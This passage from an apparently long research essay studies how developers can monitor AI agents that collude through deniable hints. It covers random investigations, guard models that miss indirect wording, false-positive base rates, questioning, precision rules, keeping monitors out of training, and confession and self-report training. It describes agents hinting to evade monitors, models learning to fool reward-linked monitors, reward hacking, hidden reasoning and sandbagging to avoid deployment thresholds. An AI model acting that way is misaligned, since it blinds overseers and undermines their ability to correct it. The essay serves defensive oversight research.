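The authority can remedy this by sometimes investigating people whom the informant has cleared. The informant can then say that she did not cause an investigation. The threat also becomes more burdensome for the offender, because he will sometimes have to retaliate against an informant who obeyed him.

The 2014 working version, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, includes an example that can be used to calculate how often the authority should do this. The offender gains 5 points from the offense and loses 10 if he is investigated and guilty. Each unit of retaliation takes 1 point from the informant and 20 from the offender. The informant gains 4 points if the authority investigates after she accuses him, and 1 if it investigates a guilty offender she had cleared.

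If the informant accuses him, an investigation rate of 50% is enough to cancel his gain. To silence her, he must threaten retaliation that outweighs what she gets from speaking up. If the authority also investigates about 5.2% of the cases in which she clears him, he has to threaten about 4.3 units of retaliation, and he would lose 87 points by carrying it out. He would lose another 10 points from the investigation itself, for a total of 97 points about 5.2% of the time, or 5 on average, which again cancels his gain from the offense. He therefore does not offend, whether he lets her report or tries to silence her.

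To protect informants, the authority in this solution ignores half the accusations it receives and investigates some people about whom it has heard nothing bad. It could pursue every accusation, but to keep informants equally safe it would then have to investigate about 10% of the people they had cleared.

In this illustration, an investigation does not harm an innocent person. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that if it does, more random investigations can increase offending, because honest conduct becomes less worthwhile. Deniability also helps malicious informants, who can make false accusations with less fear of the consequences. An AI agent might become such an informant if reporting a rival could lower the rival's reward.

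Their analysis also helps in interpreting the number of reports, which can fall because fewer people offend or because more informants are afraid. They recommend that the authority first raise the rate of random investigations until informants begin to report, then raise both investigation rates in the same proportion, which leaves an investigation exactly as revealing as before. If the number of reports then changes in either direction, offending must have fallen by at least as much. A developer could apply the same method to agents that report on one another, as long as the agents know the investigation rates and respond to them.

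The evidence that this works in practice is encouraging but thin. The 2013 version, Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, describes how the British regulator of company accounts stopped waiting for complaints and began examining many firms each year. Complaints rose from about 4 a year to about 50. The likely informants were the firms' own auditors, who could now complain without an investigation revealing that they had. However, accounting standards changed across Europe in the same period, and the economists call the case only a suggestive anecdote.

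*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* tested another way to protect people who fear retaliation, which is to have the survey system randomly alter some of their answers. In laboratory experiments, this improved the information the surveys produced. The underlying theory predicts that the popular alternative, asking people to randomize their own answers, will not help, because a frightened respondent can give the safe answer every time.

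The compliance officer described by Cheng and colleagues needs independent evidence, but random investigations provide cover without it. They also suit a monitor that punishes acts, because a speaker cannot reduce the risk of a random check by choosing softer words. A small share of random checks may be enough for informants, as in the 5.2% example. But the monitor in the collusion game would have to investigate half of all speakers to deter collusion by random checks alone, and most of those speakers might be innocent.

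## What the monitor reads and whether training sees its verdict

Investigating half of all speakers at random would take a lot of work, so most developers will want a monitor that reads messages and picks out suspicious ones. How much agents gain from being vague depends on how the monitor reads messages, what questions it can send, how precisely agents must write, and whether its verdict affects their training.

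### Judging meaning instead of wording

Hinting helps an agent avoid being flagged if the monitor flags the same proposal less often when the wording is softer. Karne (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* for guards, which are models that screen requests to a chatbot. Karne used 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models checked that the three versions had the same intent, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and kept that threshold throughout.

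| Guard | Flagged when indirect | Flagged when direct | Flagged when blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Suppose a monitor in the collusion game flagged proposals at these rates and deducted 35 points for each flag. With Llama Guard 3's rates, the speaker would lose about 33 points on average for a blunt proposal and about 5 for an indirect one. Hinting would then earn the speaker more points on average than a blunt proposal, even if it lowered uptake by 55 percentage points. With gpt-oss-safeguard's rates, hinting would earn more only if uptake fell by less than 12 percentage points.

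Monitors that read the chatbot's internal activations also missed more of the indirect requests than the blunt ones. The three in the main comparison flagged 43% to 45% of the indirect requests and 87% to 99% of the blunt ones. Combining monitors helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

Karne then tested whether a guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect and blunt requests, and added it to the guard's activations as it read indirect requests, without changing their text. The guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the chatbot would have answered, up from 26%. Adding a difference calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. This is good evidence that the guard relies heavily on bluntness, though Karne tried this on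 only one guard.

Better training can help a guard that misreads hints, but it would help less with the monitors in the collusion game, which usually recognized the hints and held back anyway.

Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The most useful measure is recall (the share of harmful requests flagged) on the indirect requests that the chatbot would have answered, because catching a request that the chatbot would have refused anyway adds little.

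| Training data | Recall on those requests | False flags, harmless indirect requests | False flags, harmless requests with words like "kill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
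| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When all the indirect examples in training were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. The usual remedy for false alarms is to add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, but this caused the opposite error. These prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Recall fell to 4% when training combined these prompts with the harmful requests in their original wording. Karne concludes that a guard will use any style of wording as a shortcut if the style appears under only one label.

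A monitor for AI agents would therefore need innocent and collusive examples at every level of directness. These are harder to collect than chatbot requests, because a developer often can't tell which vague remarks on a real channel were proposals. Simulations with assigned roles could supply the labels. How well the retraining would carry over is uncertain, since Karne studied single English requests to a chatbot. The guard trained on both kinds of request at all three levels averaged 55% recall on 24 other benchmarks, up from 44%, a much smaller gain than on the original test.

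### Reading the whole exchange

A monitor that reads whole exchanges can catch hints that depend on earlier messages, but theory shows that careful participants can keep a conversation deniable even then. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment where partners had to find each other, giving monitors more history did not reliably improve detection.

A larger problem is that most exchanges on a real channel are probably innocent. When schemers had no instructions about how to signal, the monitors caught 17% to 45% of successful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 5%. Suppose that a monitor catches 40%, and that 1 exchange in 1,000 is collusive. Out of a million exchanges, it catches 400 of the 1,000 collusive ones and also flags 49,950 innocent ones. That is about 126 flags for every case it catches. (The experiment counted false positives by agent, so applying the rate to exchanges is a simplification.)

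| Collusive exchanges | False-positive rate | Flags per case caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 2.1 |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 40% at lower false-positive rates, which is optimistic because a stricter cutoff usually misses more cases. Raising the catch rate alone would not solve the problem, because a monitor that caught every collusive exchange at a 5% false-positive rate would still raise 51 flags per case. Deployed systems typically allow false-positive rates below 5%, according to *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026).

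### Asking before punishing

If the monitor in this example punished every flagged exchange, it would punish about 125 innocent exchanges for each collusive one, but if it ignored every flag, it would catch no collusion. It could instead ask a follow-up question, which an innocent agent could answer briefly.

Asking a question therefore requires much less evidence than punishing an agent. If missing a case of collusion is 200 times as bad as asking a needless question, the monitor should ask whenever the chance of collusion is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. In the example, a flag means a 0.8% chance of collusion, which justifies a question but not a punishment.

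Punishing at 91% confidence requires odds of ten to one that the agent is colluding. A flag leaves the odds at about 1 to 125, so further evidence must be about 1,250 times as likely to come from a colluder as from an innocent agent. Suppose a check incriminates 80% of colluders and 1% of innocent agents. One incriminating result raises the chance of collusion to 39%, and a second, from an independent check with the same accuracy, raises it to 98%. If the monitor required both results, it would punish 256 collusive exchanges and about 5 innocent ones out of a million. It would leave the other 744 collusive exchanges unpunished, including 144 that it had flagged.

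The monitor would do better to ask the speaker for details it can check, such as exactly what the speaker wants done and to which files, than to ask "Did you propose collusion?" Both guilty and innocent agents can be expected to answer no to that. Asked for details, a colluder would have to either reveal the scheme or commit to an innocent plan that later actions might contradict. The monitor could also ask the partner separately what the message meant.

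The checks must use new information, since Karne's results suggest that rereading the same words would often miss the same hints. Cundy and Gleave describe a lie detector by Pacchiardi and colleagues that asks a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. The detector worked across different models. In Cundy and Gleave's own design, a cheap detector chooses which answers an expensive reviewer will check. If the model doesn't adapt to the detector, this produces an honest model with fewer expensive reviews than choosing answers at random. Both results concern lies, so applying them to hints between agents is a reasonable extension but not an established method.

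Questioning also has drawbacks. The monitor in the example would interrupt about 5% of all exchanges, and its questions would show a speaker which wordings it had flagged. It could obscure this by also questioning some unflagged agents at random.

### Requiring precise proposals

A developer could instead forbid vague proposals and require agents to state the action, the files involved and the time. The monitor then only has to recognize vagueness, which is easier than working out intent. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) gives a similar example from drug regulation. A regulator may not know whether a company has tested a product for side effects, but can easily object to a press release that says only "a small minority" of participants lost their hair.

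An experiment in Munich tested such a rule with 158 people, who played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, a sender saw a random number from 0 to 5 and could tell a receiver about it or stay silent. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Senders could not lie. In one version they could give any range containing the true number, so a sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5". In the other they had to give the exact number or say nothing.

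Their model predicts that precision will cause more silence. Put the numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 and let χ be the share of naive receivers, who assume that a silent sender is average. The others realize that silent senders have low numbers. Suppose everyone below a cutoff ω stays silent. A sender exactly at the cutoff gets a guess of ω by disclosing it. Silence gets a guess of 1/2 from naive receivers and ω/2 from the others. The sender is indifferent when:

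ω = χ/2 + (1 − χ)ω/2, which gives ω = χ/(1 + χ)

If half the receivers are naive, the lowest third of senders stay silent under the precise rule. When ranges are allowed, everyone discloses, but senders stretch the range upward and naive receivers guess its midpoint. The model predicts that receivers' average squared error will be about 48% lower under the precise rule in this case.

In the experiment, senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague and 51.5% of the time when they had to be exact. Under the precise rule, they almost never disclosed a 0 or 1, but usually disclosed a 3, 4 or 5. Receivers' average error did not differ significantly between the two versions, though it was lower under the precise rule among the 828 of 1,185 observations where senders behaved exactly as the theory predicts. That is weaker evidence, because a real rule also has to work when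 people behave unexpectedly. The benefit was clearer for naive receivers, whose errors fell by a quarter of a point even with all senders included.

More silence could help a monitor, because agents that stayed silent in the collusion game recruited far fewer partners than agents that hinted. But agents have good reasons to be vague when they are uncertain or still exploring an idea, and a strict rule could stop them from sharing early suspicions or half-formed plans. A developer could limit the rule to messages that ask another agent to act. American law makes a similar distinction. Defendants may refuse to testify, but most courts require those who do to answer questions on every relevant issue.

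Agents can also lie, unlike the senders in the experiment. An agent could write a precise, innocent request that its partner would understand as something else. The rule therefore works best when the monitor can compare the stated plan with what the agents do.

### Keeping the verdict out of the reward

Agents may learn to evade any monitor whose verdict affects their reward, as models did in the experiments with reasoning monitors and weaker lie detectors. A developer can avoid this by using the monitor only to test finished models.

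In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott uses invented numbers to illustrate the advantage of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one that behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models trained without the test, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes is therefore 50% likely to be aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, and the test is easy to evade, misaligned models learn to pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%.

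However, only 18% of models pass the test when it isn't used in training, so the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passed. The method also depends on having some good training ideas and a good test. If 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a passing model would have only a 2% chance of being aligned.

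A compromise is to train against one monitor and keep another for checking. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses chain-of-thought monitors, points out that this works only if the two fail in different cases. Two monitors that read the same messages may be too similar for this. Training on the outcomes of agents' actions and reserving their written reasoning for checks would be safer. To test whether two monitors are independent enough, an experimenter could train a model against one and measure how much worse the other becomes at detecting the remaining misbehavior.

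Keeping a monitor out of training also takes careful procedures. Google's penalty on written reasoning was accidental, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for similar mistakes. Developers can create a weaker form of the same pressure if they keep adjusting a training run until the monitor stops flagging the model, because this selects for models that pass even though the verdict never enters the reward.

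### Rewarding admissions separately

A developer can also reward an agent for admitting misconduct without lowering its reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After each answer, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and reports whether it complied. A separate scoring model rewards this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

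In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might confess even if it can fool the scorer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it cheats. If it then lies in its confession, it again has a 50% chance of fooling the confession's scorer. An honest account of exactly how it cheated is easy to write and verify, and if that account convinces the scorer more than half the time, it has a higher expected reward than lying.

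OpenAI tested this by training answers and confessions with the same weak judge, which was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the judge by labeling sentences in its answers with false word counts. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of these failures.

Confessions could help reveal hints because an agent can admit to making a vague proposal without losing the reward it earned from the proposal. For the same reason, confessions don't remove the reward for collusion. The developer can use them to find and fix the flaw that rewarded collusion, but if admissions start to lower the task reward, the agent again has a reason to conceal what it did.

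Hints may also be harder to confess than obvious cheating. OpenAI found that confessions usually failed when the model was confused about whether it had broken a rule. Training can make a model's proposals vaguer without the model reasoning about evasion, so it might honestly report that it had proposed nothing improper. In a test of deliberate underperformance, some confessions became less complete after training. The model admitted that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out what they didn't think to ask about.

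Confession training updates the same weights that produce the agent's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is off while the main model works. Training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves, so developers can make the reporter as suspicious as they like.

Lee and colleagues instead trained agents to report themselves while they were misbehaving. They trained each model on about 400 pairs of example runs in which the agent called a reporting tool whenever it took a step towards a hidden task. In 15 test environments, the rate of successful attacks that went undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents made almost no false reports. Monitors with a 5% false-positive rate missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that self-reports caught, so combining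 self-reports with a monitor is more promising than combining two monitors that read the same text. These agents carried out their hidden tasks alone, so it remains to be tested whether an agent would also report a hint to a partner.

### The cost of leaving a fault in place

A developer who keeps the monitor's verdict out of training may end up with a model they know misbehaves. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* offers a simple way to think about whether to train the misbehavior away. It sorts the models that training might produce into aligned models, misaligned models that the monitor can catch, and misaligned models that it can't. In the case of hints, the three groups would be models that don't collude, models that collude plainly, and models that collude only in deniable language.

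Call their probabilities a, w and h. Training against the monitor removes the detectable group. Let R be the factor by which it also multiplies the ratio of aligned to hidden models. The chance of a hidden colluder after training is then h/(h + Ra), which is no higher than before only if h + Ra is at least 1. Because a, w and h add up to 1, this means:

R ≥ 1 + w/a

In the post's example, the model has a 60% chance of being detectable, at least a 30% chance of being aligned and at most a 10% chance of being hidden. If the chances are exactly 60%, 30% and 10%, R must be at least 3.

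| | Aligned | Misaligned and detectable | Misaligned and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After, R = 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| After, R = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| After, R = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

When R is 1, training raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but also raises the chance of a hidden colluder from 10% to 25%. Refusing to train could be right if a hidden colluder might do irreversible damage and the monitor can stop a detectable one. Refusing is harder to justify for frequent, minor faults, which make a model less useful and from which the developer learns little after the first few cases. The framework alone can't settle whether to train, because nobody has a reliable way to measure R.

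The developer can also use the monitor's findings without penalizing the model. During one training run, OpenAI used a monitor to find two reward hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Staff fixed the underlying bugs by hand, and the rate of hacking fell sharply. A developer could similarly respond to collusion by changing the task so that the forbidden scheme no longer earns points. This is slower than adding a penalty because someone has to understand and repair each flaw, but agents then gain nothing by proposing the scheme in vaguer terms.

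Discarding the attempts that a monitor flags is less safe, because training would no longer reinforce plain proposals but would still reinforce hints that the monitor missed.

If developers train against a monitor, they may be able to reverse some of the damage later. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a 2026 paper, started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and write reasoning that hid the cheating. A monitor reading that reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. After further training with one variant of the paper's method, the monitor caught 54.5%, and the model cheated much less often. But the monitor now also flagged 20.1% of honest attempts. At that rate, if 1 attempt in 1,000 were dishonest, the monitor would raise about 370 flags for each dishonest attempt it caught.
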